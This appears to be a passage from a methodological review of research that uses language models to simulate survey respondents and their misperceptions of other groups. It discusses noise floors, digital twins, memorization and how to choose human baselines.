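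Kang and colleagues gave each simulated person a long life story, written by a base model as answers to ten interview questions. The first asked for the story of the person's life, and later ones covered their neighborhood, political views and health. Each prompt included the model's earlier answers, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted them or contained stray text such as computer code. This produced about 41,000 stories. They matched the stories to the real respondents by age, party and other traits, then had base models continue each story with an answer to the survey question.

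The warmth scale in the data from Moore-Berg and colleagues was converted to five options, each covering about 20 points. On that scale, Democrats' real overestimate was 1.09 steps and Republicans' was 1.18. The table compares the overestimates simulated from a simple list of demographic traits with those simulated from a life story.

| | Democrats, trait list | Democrats, life story | Republicans, trait list | Republicans, life story |
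|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 2.22 | 1.09 | 2.92 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.42 | 0.23 | −0.77 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.71 | 0.58 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.63 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 1.06 |

The life stories brought the simulated partisans' error in judging the other party's hostility closer to real partisans' overestimate in all ten comparisons. With only a trait list, Llama's simulated partisans underestimated the other party's hostility, while Qwen's exaggerated it far more than real people do.

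Mixtral's nearly perfect figures are partly luck. The overestimate is the simulated guess minus the simulated attitude, so if both are too high or too low by the same amount, the errors cancel. For Democrats, the Wasserstein distance between Mixtral's answers and real people's was 0.170, more than five times Qwen2.5's 0.031.

The size of the improvement also depends on which simple prompt the life stories are compared with. They reduced Qwen2.5's distance from real Democrats' answers by 81% compared with the trait list. Compared with a short biography containing the same kind of traits, they reduced the distance by 49% for Democrats and almost not at all for Republicans (0.080 to 0.079). The "up to" 87% improvement in the paper's abstract is a best case.

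The second survey asked 1,536 partisans whether they would support six ways of undermining democracy, such as reducing the number of voting stations in towns that favor the other party, and whether they thought most members of the other party would do the same to them. Both parties greatly overestimated the other's willingness. With the trait list, the five models on average reproduced about half of each party's overestimate. With the life stories, they reproduced 78% of Democrats' overestimate and 65% of Republicans'. With shorter stories from an earlier method, they reproduced 60% and 69%, so the extra length helped only with Democrats.

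The third survey, by Pew, measures partisan hostility but not people's mistaken guesses about it. Respondents said whether members of each party are more moral, lazy or honest than other Americans, but they didn't guess how others would answer. A model that matches these ratings is doing the usual task of predicting attitudes.

Kang and colleagues also gave the life stories to GPT-4o, which wrote notes on each person's politics and reasoned about how they would answer. On the democracy questions, the simulated Democrats' overestimate averaged 0.460, very close to the real Democrats' 0.445. But the simulated answers were far too alike. Dividing each figure by its published effect size gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 for GPT-4o's answers and about 0.24 for people's. On the warmth questions, the simulated Democrats made the opposite mistake, slightly underestimating Republicans' hostility.

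In further tests with Mistral-Small, longer stories matched people's answers better, and rejecting inconsistent passages reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Kang and colleagues lengthened the stories by asking more interview questions, and the sixth on their list is about political views. If they asked the questions in that order, only the longest stories included an answer to it, so that answer, rather than length, could explain the better match.

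### Guesses about support for climate action

In the Global Climate Change Survey, roughly 130,000 people in 125 countries said whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, and guessed what share of people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but the average guess was 43%. People guessed too low in every country, according to Our World in Data.

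In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to predict people's average guess of public support for climate action in each country. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by 7.6 percentage points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0.

These errors are small compared with people's own mistake, which averaged 29 points per country. But people's guesses don't vary much between countries. A regression on eight facts about each country explained 59% of the variation in guesses and missed new countries by 4.8 points on average. Without those facts, the typical miss would be roughly $4.8/\sqrt{1-0.59}\approx 7.5$ points. Predicting the worldwide average guess for every country would therefore be about as accurate as Claude. From the country's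 name alone, the better models seem to predict how pessimistic people are in general, but their errors give no evidence that they can predict where people are more pessimistic.

Powdthavee and Geiger also told the models what share of each country's people were actually willing to pay. The average error fell to 5.35 points for both Claude and Llama. This is better than subtracting 29 points from actual support in every country, which would miss by about 7 points, judging by how much the gaps vary.

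The same information made the other two models worse. GPT-4o mini's error rose to 13.8 points and Gemini's to 14.9, because their predictions followed actual support too closely. When Powdthavee and Geiger supplied all the facts they had, including income and education, these models predicted that people would underestimate support by only 15 and 14 points, about half as much as they actually do.

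Giving a model the actual level of support also reduces the savings from using one, because researchers need a survey to measure support and could add a question to it about what others would do. The models are more useful where a survey has already measured support but didn't ask people to guess what others would do. When given all the facts, Claude predicted people's guesses about as well as the regression, which was fitted to guesses from most of the other countries.

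Some of the models were trained after the survey's release, so they may have seen its results. When Powdthavee and Geiger swapped the country names but kept the other facts, the errors barely changed, so the models probably weren't recalling the results in that test. They could still have recalled them when given only a country's name. Predictions were also less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access, where surveys are scarcer.

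On 24 questions about Americans' guesses of support for climate policies, Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's was 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's was 17.0. Gemini gave no predictions, probably because of its safety filters.

### Digital twins of the same partisans

A digital twin is a model that predicts one person's answers from detailed information about them. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, made twins of the people surveyed by Moore-Berg and colleagues, using details such as party, ideology, age, education and income. They compared the twins' overestimates with the four from the original survey, which ranged from 24 to 38 points.

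Qwen3.8-27B came closest, with an average miss of 15.8 points. Qwen3.5-27B missed by 18.0, GPT-5.4 by 23.3, GPT-4.1-mini by 44.8, Llama 4 Scout by 69.4 and Llama 3.1 8B by 80.4. The last three did worse than a model that predicted no misperception, which would miss by 30 points because that is the average of the four real overestimates.

The twins were also poor at identifying which people exaggerated most. Among members of the same party, the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged 0.22 for GPT-5.4, the best model on this measure, and 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

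More detail about each person didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues also made twins of 1,387 partisans from another dataset, working from their party alone, nine facts about them or a written summary of a much longer profile. GPT-5.4 came closest to the real overestimates with the summary, but Qwen3.8 did worst with it, missing by 29 points compared with 20 for the nine facts. These partisans had never answered the questions, so their twins are still compared with the original respondents.

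This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that life stories helped. But they had base models choose among five options, whereas Wang and colleagues asked several chat models for numbers from 0 to 100. The two studies can't show whether the kind of model, the answer format or the stories themselves made the difference.

Wang and colleagues corrected much of the error by measuring how far off the twins were for a small sample of the original respondents and adjusting the predictions by that amount. With 25 people, GPT-4.1-mini's average error fell from 47 points to 15, and with 500 it fell to 3.5. Nearly all of this improvement came from the real answers. For GPT-5.4, the most useful model in this test, adding the twins to 25 real answers reduced the variance of the estimate by 5%, about as much as surveying one more person. For GPT-4.1-mini, adding the twins made the estimate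 slightly less precise.

### Choosing what to score

The choice of target can completely reverse a ranking. With all the facts supplied, Claude predicted people's guesses about climate action best, followed by Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini. If Powdthavee and Geiger had scored the same answers as estimates of actual support, Gemini would have come first, at 14 points too low on average, and Claude last, at 27. All four would also have beaten people, who were 29 points too low. (That would be an odd contest, since the prompt contained the right answer.)

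A change that makes a model more accurate can leave it no more humanlike. In the study by Jeoung and colleagues, GPT-4 exaggerated Republicans' positions about twice as much as people did, so its estimates were too extreme both as predictions of Republicans' actual positions and as simulations of people's guesses. A prompt that removed all of the exaggeration would make the estimates accurate, but they would be about as far from people's guesses as before, and too moderate instead of too extreme.

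When the goal is accuracy, people's error is the score to beat, as with the crowd workers in the study by Meister and colleagues. But a model meant to reproduce people's guesses fails if its mistakes are smaller than theirs, because those guesses are the reference distribution. A suitable human baseline would then be how closely the guesses of a second, similar group of people match those of the first.

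A benchmark's designers therefore need to say which target they chose and word the prompt to match. If they tell a model to play a Democrat and ask what percentage of Republicans support a policy, the model could reasonably give either the true figure or a typical Democrat's guess. Asking for Democrats' average guess removes the ambiguity.

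## How close a perfect predictor could come

A model can beat the human baseline and still be far from the best possible score, called the noise floor. Even a perfect predictor would show this much error because the reference distribution comes from a sample. The noise floor depends mainly on the number of respondents.

### Deriving the noise floor

Suppose a share $p$ of a group would choose an option, and $n$ randomly chosen members answer the question. The share in the sample varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Unless $n$ is tiny, these chance errors roughly follow a bell curve, and their average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. On that option, a perfect predictor should therefore expect to miss by

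$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

Total variation distance is half the sum of the misses over all options, so the noise floor is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{2p_k(1-p_k)}{\pi n}}.$$

If four options are equally popular, every $p_k$ is 0.25. With 18 respondents, the expected miss is 0.081 on each option, so the floor, which is half the sum of the four misses, is 0.16. With 1,000 respondents, the expected miss is 0.011 on each option and the floor is 0.02.

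In Meister and colleagues' study, about 18 people from each party or sex rated each book, and each book had about 38 ratings in all. A large group in a Pew poll, such as men or Democrats, could realistically include a thousand people.

The benchmark's own figures give a check on the first result. The error of 0.115 for 30 random draws rescales to $0.115\times\sqrt{30/18}\approx 0.15$ for 18 draws. This is slightly below 0.16, as it should be, because real answers are rarely spread evenly and uneven ones vary less from sample to sample. (The 0.115 also averages over all three datasets. On the international questions alone, the error of 30 draws was 0.092.)

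The table sets these floors beside the average errors of GPT-4 and the individual crowd workers.

| | Books | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor (estimated) | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.228 | 0.180 |
| Workers | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| Uniform guess | 0.223 | 0.381 |

Sampling noise hardly matters on the opinion questions, where GPT-4 had much lower error than the workers but still about nine times that of a perfect predictor. On the books, knowing everything about a group's tastes would have improved on the uniform guess by only 0.07, which partly explains why the models did not get far below that guess's error of 0.223. The workers' errors above 0.223 still reflect wrong beliefs about who reads what, because noise raises the uniform guess's error too.

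If a predictor's mistakes and the sampling errors are unrelated, their squares roughly add, so subtracting the floor from the score doesn't give the predictor's own error. The workers' own error on the books would then be about $\sqrt{0.257^2-0.15^2}\approx 0.21$, compared with 0.17 for both GPT-4 and the uniform guess. Noisy references make good and bad predictors look more alike than they are. The workers' measured error was 15% larger than the uniform guess's, but their own error was about a quarter larger.

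A predictor can score below the floor on a single question by luck, but luck should nearly average out over the 940 combinations of book and group. An average well below the floor would be suspicious, because only a predictor with access to the sample's results could match its random errors so consistently.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every respondent counts equally. In a weighted survey, some count for more than others, which gives chance more influence. The number of equally weighted respondents that would produce the same noise is approximately

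$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the rest have 1.5, the poll is as noisy as an unweighted one with 800.

Researchers also have to decide whether to use the weights at all. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark from July 2026, left them out and measured the effect. In both the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, and the World Values Survey, weighting changed the answer distributions by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.0003. That is far smaller than the models' errors, but on an evenly split yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.0003 is a shift of 2 points, more than the 1.3 points of sampling noise with 1,000 respondents. Weights also can't fully correct for people who never answer surveys, so even a perfect predictor of national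 opinion could fail to match the survey results.

Wording creates a similar gap between a group's views and its measured answers. For *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues gave models the official English version of every question, even if respondents had answered it in another language. If a translation is worded slightly more strongly than the English, a perfect prediction of how the group would answer the English question won't match its measured answers. Presentation also affects models' answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of two Claude models' single answers to General Social Survey questions, while rerunning the same prompt changed only 1–3%.

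Opinions also change while researchers collect data. The same benchmark pools General Social Survey answers from 2016 to 2024, and its prompts describe a respondent's demographics without giving the year. If support for a policy rose steadily from 40% to 50% over that period, the pooled figure would be about 45%, and a model that predicted the latest figure exactly would be about 5 points off.

Sampling noise grows quickly when researchers combine several traits to define a group. Suppose 120 of 1,000 respondents are Black, 60 of those are women, and 20 of those women have a college degree. With four equally popular options, the noise floor is 0.02 for the whole sample, 0.06 for Black respondents, 0.09 for Black women and 0.15 for Black women with a degree. A model could predict all four equally well and still seem to get worse as the groups get smaller. Hu and colleagues left out groups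 defined by more than one trait for this reason, and used single-trait groups only from the five surveys with enough respondents. Pooling several years of a survey would add respondents, but it would also mix in changes of opinion over time.

### Estimating the floor from the respondents

Researchers who have the individual answers can estimate the noise floor without a formula, using a split-half test. They divide the respondents at random into two halves and measure the distance between the halves' distributions. Each half has twice the sampling variance of the full sample, so the difference between the halves has four times the full sample's variance. The distance is therefore about twice the noise floor, and failing to halve it makes the best possible score look worse than it is.

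Bootstrapping avoids splitting the sample into small halves. Researchers draw a new sample from the original respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and measure how much it differs from the original sample. They repeat this many times and average the differences. If each new sample is as large as the original, it differs from the original by about as much as the original differs from the population.

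Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used bootstrapped samples of respondents to get a lower bound for their dataset, SubPOP. They trained models to predict how groups had answered 3,229 questions from Pew polls, then tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions, which came from other Pew polls, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over 22 groups.

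| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Best trained model (Llama 3 70B) | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Same model, best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |

With a prompt alone, Llama covered 27% of the distance between the uniform guess and the lower bound on both surveys. Training raised this to 57% on OpinionQA and 64% on the General Social Survey. Several untrained models did worse than the uniform guess, including Llama 3 70B with a different prompt (0.209 and 0.247), although Suh and colleagues call that guess an upper bound.

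The trained model's remaining error is about three times the resampling bound, so surveying more people wouldn't eliminate it. But the bound covers only sampling noise. Every resample draws on the same respondents, question wording and years, so resampling can't detect bias in the survey.

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* uses a different baseline. It reports that the distance between models and people was 1.5 to 2 times a "within-human inter-trait baseline" of about 0.32, and treats this as evidence of error beyond sampling noise. If that baseline is the distance between people with different traits, it includes their real disagreements as well as sampling noise, so a model could fall below it and still describe each group badly.

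### What a score of 100 requires

A perfect match on *SimBench*, which scores 100, includes the sample's chance errors, so even a perfect predictor should expect less. With the uniform guess at 0, its expected score is approximately

$$100\left(1-\frac{\text{noise floor}}{\text{average error of the uniform guess}}\right).$$

This comes to $100(1-0.02/0.381)\approx 95$ for the contentious opinion questions and $100(1-0.15/0.223)\approx 33$ for the books. A model scoring 30 would therefore be nearly perfect on the books but mediocre on the opinion questions.

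Claude 3.7 Sonnet's top score of 40.8 is an average across cases on which a perfect predictor would reach many different scores. In 7,167 of the benchmark's cases, models predict the answers of everyone in a dataset, and in the other 6,343 they predict the answers of a group with one named trait. Hu and colleagues left most of the small samples out of the second set, so noise probably explains little of the 59-point shortfall from 100 there.

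Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before the answer didn't help. Chat training improved predictions when people mostly agreed and worsened them when opinion was divided. The models' predictions were least accurate for religious and ideological groups. The benchmark appeared at a 2026 conference, but the leading models in its published ranking date from the first half of 2025. Scores correlated strongly (0.94) with performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, so current models would probably do better than 40.8.

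### How many respondents a prediction is worth

A score can also take the form of a number of people. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define a model's equivalent sample size as the amount of real data that an ordinary statistical method needs to predict as well as the model does. If $e_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model's error and $e_N$ is the expected error of the statistical method after training on $N$ people, the equivalent sample size is

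$$N^*=\min\{N: e_N\le e_{\text{LLM}}\}.$$

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey of US households. Each prompt described a person's age, job, education, health, family and other traits, and GPT-4 had to fill in a missing fact. They then trained two standard methods, a regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), on samples of increasing size.

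| Fact to predict | GPT-4's error | Worth at least, in respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 24% wrong | 590–676 |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 41–59 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 | 17–20 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 |

The last column gives the lower limits of 95% confidence intervals against the two methods, so the true values could be higher. GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on smoking and home ownership, but its predictions were worth hundreds of respondents on home ownership and possibly only one on smoking. This may be because few people smoke. If 12% do, copying one randomly chosen person's answer for everybody is wrong only $2\times 0.12\times 0.88\approx 21\%$ of the time.

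These are predictions about individuals, but the same unit works for opinion distributions and puts people, models and surveys on one scale. For example, GPT-4's error on the contentious opinion questions matched that of a random sample of about 17 people. Gao and colleagues trace this simpler version to Erev and colleagues (2007), who counted how many observations a plain average needs to predict as well as a theory of behavior. The result depends on the statistical method used for comparison. A weak method needs more data to match the model, which makes the model look more valuable, so Gao and colleagues recommend choosing a strong one.

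### People's own consistency

How consistently a person answers limits how well their answer can be predicted. Suppose each answer differs from the average by a stable part plus a temporary part that changes each time the person is asked. The correlation between two rounds of answers, $r$, is then the stable part's share of the variance. A predictor that estimated the stable part exactly would explain only that share. The person's own earlier answer would explain only $r^2$, because it has its own temporary part.

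In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used this limit to judge digital twins that models had built from people's earlier survey answers. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and the predicted answers, and compared what was left. The twins explained 3% of the variation between people, compared with a limit of 54% from repeated surveys. By the reasoning above, a person's own earlier answer would explain about 29%, roughly nine times as much as the twins did.

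The study covers more than 400,000 participants, but the 3% comes from 1,728 people who answered 133 questions. The limit is approximate because it comes from the larger panel they belonged to, whose members repeated a different set of questions. Most of the 400,000 come from 210 social science experiments that Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Models explained about 6% of the individual variation in those experiments, and 11% on four questions from the American National Election Study, mostly on the ones about party and ideology.

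When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the personal profiles 10,000 times, the explained share never exceeded 0.03%, so the twins did contain some information about their owners. But the profiles gave little information about how a person would differ from others on a particular new question. A prediction based on the average of everyone else's answers, with no personal information, tracked people's answers more closely than the twins did. The twins' answers also varied too little, with a standard deviation typically 65% of that of people's answers.

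A better-known result by Park and colleagues, which Ahn and colleagues cite, looks incompatible with these results, but it uses a measure on which knowing what most people say raises the score. Agents built from self-reports by about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews, predicted General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If 80% of people answer yes and the typical person repeats their answer 90% of the time, always predicting yes scores 89% (80/90) on this measure without any knowledge of individuals.

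Retest figures also depend on the time between rounds. After two weeks, some people may remember what they said, and over longer periods some change their minds. Because of such changes, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* treats the consistency between answers given two years apart as a lower bound.

A simulated respondent isn't better for being more consistent than people are. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models repeat a survey of 68 questions. The median correlation between a model's answers in different rounds was 0.99, compared with 0.78 in published studies of people.

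None of this limits how well anyone can predict a group's opinion distribution. Suppose everyone in a large group flips a coin to answer a yes-or-no question. Their answers in two rounds have no correlation, so no one can predict an individual's answer better than chance. But about half the group says yes each time, so a prediction of 50% is nearly perfect. The 54% limit therefore doesn't apply to the crowd workers' task, where the limit is the noise floor.

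### The close match with the General Social Survey

*When Synthetic Users Fail* gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents and tested how well they predicted those people's answers to ten General Social Survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. The best model predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. It tied with the demographic lookup table and did worse than a regression on the same traits, which predicted 62.2% correctly.

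The same models did much better on the overall distribution. When they wrote a probability for each option, their pooled predictions had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023 from the real distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum. When they gave single answers, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090. The paper describes the written predictions as "essentially the human distribution". Reweighting the profiles to match the population had almost no effect on the results.

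The match was less close than those small numbers suggest, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to a miss of about 12 percentage points, and 0.023 to about 18. For single answers, the equivalent misses are 27 to 33 points. The survey has about 8,600 answers per question, so a perfect predictor would typically miss by less than half a point. The models' estimates were accurate enough to show whether a view is common or rare, but they can't replace the survey.

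A good national match is also weak evidence that a model can estimate the views of groups within the country. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, but some models answered as if politics largely determined the response. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, it misidentified the group most inclined toward a view in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

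On the World Values Survey, the written distributions were also further off, at 0.037 to 0.046 for the three better models. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to produce a usable distribution 85% of the time.

### Have the models seen the results?

The General Social Survey is among the most widely published surveys in the United States, so the models may have learned some of its results during training. *When Synthetic Users Fail* acknowledges that this would bring the models' answers closer to the overall distribution. Exact recall can't be the whole explanation, because a model that repeated the published percentages would miss by far less than 12 points. But having learned only that most Americans favor legal marijuana could still help a model a lot.

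Memorization is a greater threat to tests of group opinion than to tests of individual prediction. Polling organizations publish the distribution of answers to their questions, often broken down by party, age and sex, and news reports repeat these figures. Individual respondents' answers are in data files that are much less likely to appear in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that asking for whole distributions largely protects *SimBench* from memorization.

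Familiar material can raise a fine-tuned model's score. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from their collection of experiments. When Ahn and colleagues tested it, it explained 7.6% of the individual variation in experiments it had trained on and 0.7% in the others. Fine-tuning also helped on entirely new experiments, where the model's predicted distributions were 26% closer to people's than before fine-tuning.

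The safest test uses results published after the model's training data ended. Gao and colleagues chose survey data released in October 2024 for a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023. The model could still have learned from earlier waves of the survey that married people often own homes, but the researchers wanted to measure that kind of general knowledge.

The crowd-worker comparison contains a rough test of the same kind, since the Pew results were already public and the book ratings were new. With the estimated noise removed, GPT-4's error was 39% lower than the workers' on the Pew questions and 18% lower on the book ratings. Memorized poll results could explain this difference, but so could the fact that people write far more about what Republicans think of guns than about which novels they like. Asking models and people to predict a poll before its results come out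 would rule out memorization.

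## Which people to test, and how

The same model can beat one group of people and lose to another, so the result depends on which group researchers test. Researchers also choose what to tell participants, what to ask them for and how to combine their answers. The table shows these choices in the main studies.

| Study | Who answered | About whom | What they saw | What they gave | What researchers scored | Bonus for accuracy |
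|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkin and colleagues | 2,100 US adults | The other party | A statement | One percentage | Average guess | None mentioned |
| Graham and colleagues | 2,212 website visitors | A typical liberal or conservative | A moral questionnaire | Ratings | Average rating | None mentioned |
| Jeoung and colleagues | Election-study respondents | Each party | A policy scale | A position, usually from 1 to 7 | Average position | None mentioned |
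| Ahler and Sood | Online workers | Each party's supporters | The name of a social group | One percentage | Average guess | For some |
| Dias and colleagues | 9,405 people in five studies | Both parties | A policy scale | 20 tokens | Single guesses and all combined | For some |
| Meister and colleagues | 620 online workers | Six US groups | The group's name, sometimes with five related results | A percentage per option | Probably several guesses pooled | None mentioned |
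| Duan and colleagues | 258 online workers | Women and men | A comment and a definition of toxicity | One percentage | Single guesses and small crowds | None mentioned |
| Strimling and colleagues | 555 online participants | Nobody else | A behavior and a situation | Their own rating | Each person's distance from the average | Not applicable |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a rough way to judge how well researchers document such baselines. Its criteria include reporting what resources participants could use and explaining any difference between how researchers summarize people's scores and the model's. Meister and colleagues report how they recruited and paid their workers, but not whether the workers could search the web. They also don't explain why they compared what was probably a pooled human guess with one answer from a model.

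Strimling and colleagues state that people and models had different tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also requires this disclosure, but disclosing the difference doesn't remove it. Amin and colleagues matched the tasks more closely by giving people and models the same definitions and answer format.

### Specialists

The table includes no tests of specialists, who should be harder for models to beat. The largest comparison between specialists and a language model used experiments rather than opinion polls. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested GPT-4 on 476 treatments from earlier experiments. A treatment is something that might change people's attitudes, such as a short text about vaccines. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond under each condition, which gave a forecast of the treatment's effect.

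Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports that these forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects and were as accurate as human experts' forecasts. They were just as accurate for studies published after GPT-4's training, so memorized results can't explain the correlation. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in how demographic groups responded to a treatment.

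Ashokkumar is the first author of the study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, says this version covers 70 experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments, but it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes. GPT-4 was several generations old by then, and current models may compare differently with experts.

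Forecasts that are double the real effects have the same average error as always forecasting no effect, even when they correlate highly with those effects. If a treatment moves opinion by 3 points, forecasts of 6 and 0 are both 3 points off.

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The pooled forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Testing only GPT-3.5 would have suggested that models can't do the task.

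To find out how much expertise helps, researchers need to give specialists and lay people the same questions. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) did this with 54 experts and 512 people from Prolific. They made predictions about 20 experiments with a game in which players contribute to a shared pot. Forecasters saw how well groups did without punishment, then predicted how well the groups would do when players could punish one another. Only one expert and 12 Prolific participants made fewer than the required ten predictions, so recruiting a few dozen experts for such a task is feasible.

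For opinion prediction, the specialists should be people who work with survey results, such as pollsters. An interest in politics isn't enough, since the most politically engaged respondents in *The Perception Gap* made the largest errors.

### Why predicting an effect is a different task

A treatment effect is the difference between two averages, so an error that affects both averages equally cancels out. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and 43% do after reading a message. A forecaster who predicts 60% and 63% gets the effect exactly right, although both levels are 20 points too high. Another who predicts 42% and 41% is off by only 2 points each time but gets the direction of the effect wrong.

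Good forecasts of experiments therefore don't show that a model can estimate what Republicans think. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the converse point in its title, that accurate opinion distributions don't show that a model can forecast what would change those opinions. In the GPT-4 study, the task closest to opinion prediction was forecasting how effects differ between demographic groups, and the correlations for that task were low.

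### Members, outsiders and crowds

Members usually predict their own group's views at least as well as outsiders do, so testing only outsiders tends to give language models an easier baseline to beat. Testing both members and outsiders and reporting their scores separately avoids this problem. Models also learn from text that members of the group wrote, so they fit only loosely the label of outsiders by design that Amin and colleagues give them. This weakens the case for comparing models only with human outsiders.

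The choice of whom to test should matter most for small, close-knit groups. Amin and colleagues expect people to keep an advantage there, because members know the group well and models may have little reliable text about it. A model could predict such a group's views better than general crowd workers do and still do worse than the group's own members. Amin and colleagues also note that for some high-stakes decisions, the people affected should have a direct say even if a model could predict their answers.

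The mix of predictors can also distort the human score. If most predictors are Democrats, as in Meister and colleagues' study, the average mostly reflects how well Democrats predict. Recruiting equal numbers from each party, or weighting the parties equally afterward, fixes this.

Pooling people's estimates makes them harder to beat, because some of their errors cancel, so the fairest comparisons set one person against one model answer, or a crowd against several models. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the pooled forecasts of 12 models with those of a crowd of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions about future events, and found them about equally accurate. Models have improved since then. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a later Forecasting Research Institute report, which found that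 models have probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench benchmark.

People and models should also answer the same questions. Each participant in the study by Strimling and colleagues rated only 50 of the 555 scenarios, so some might have had an easier set. The researchers therefore also compared each person with GPT-4.5 on that person's 50 scenarios, and the results were almost identical.

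### Question order and answer format

Participants who give their own answer before guessing a group's probably guess closer to their own. This makes their guesses more accurate when they agree with most of the group and less accurate when they don't, so it could raise or lower the average score. To measure the effect, a study could ask half the participants for their own answer before they guess and the other half afterward.

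Asking for one estimate can also change the next, though the evidence is weak. Ahler and Sood asked people what share of American men and women drink diet soda. The real figures are 23% for men and 24% for women, but the average guesses were 30.0% and 46.2%. Another group estimated the share for all Americans first, then guessed 27.4% for men and 46.7% for women. The estimated gap between the sexes was 19 points in this group, compared with 16 in the first, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

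Asking for a number "out of every 100" instead of a percentage seems to make little difference. In Ahler and Sood's test, the average overestimate was 18.9 points with the percentage wording and 1.2 points larger with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the shares add up to 100% didn't help much either.

Asking people to sort 100 imaginary group members into the answer options is a bigger change, because they have to decide where the unusual members go. It would probably reduce exaggeration only a little, since the similar token task that Dias and colleagues used had a modest effect. The extra work isn't worth it when researchers need just one percentage.

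Worked examples in the instructions can influence guesses too. Meister and colleagues showed workers a sample answer in which 30% of a group owned guns and 70% didn't, and used the same numbers whether the workers were guessing about Americans as a whole or about Democrats. Ahler and Sood warn that people may anchor on a figure they have just seen, which makes guesses more alike and can bias them. Using an example from outside the survey, and varying its numbers between participants, would reduce this risk.

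### Examples, the web and chatbots

Real survey results from the target group usually improve both people's and models' predictions, so both should see the same results. They should also get the same definitions and instructions. If only the model gets detailed instructions, its score partly reflects that help. When Amin and colleagues gave one model increasingly detailed prompts for the toxicity task, adding a definition, then the levels of the scale, then examples, its estimates shifted enough to turn underestimates into overestimates or the reverse.

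If the results are already online, people with web access can copy them, which can make the test pointless. Ahler and Sood point out that paying for accuracy gives people a reason to look answers up. In their timing experiment, they checked for this by counting guesses within one point of the truth. Researchers can also add questions whose answers almost nobody would know without searching.

Miller reports that newer models are harder to test because they can search the web. Hewitt and colleagues tested a model on studies published after its training, but that check no longer works for a model that can look those studies up. Miller suggests using an archive of studies that have never been online.

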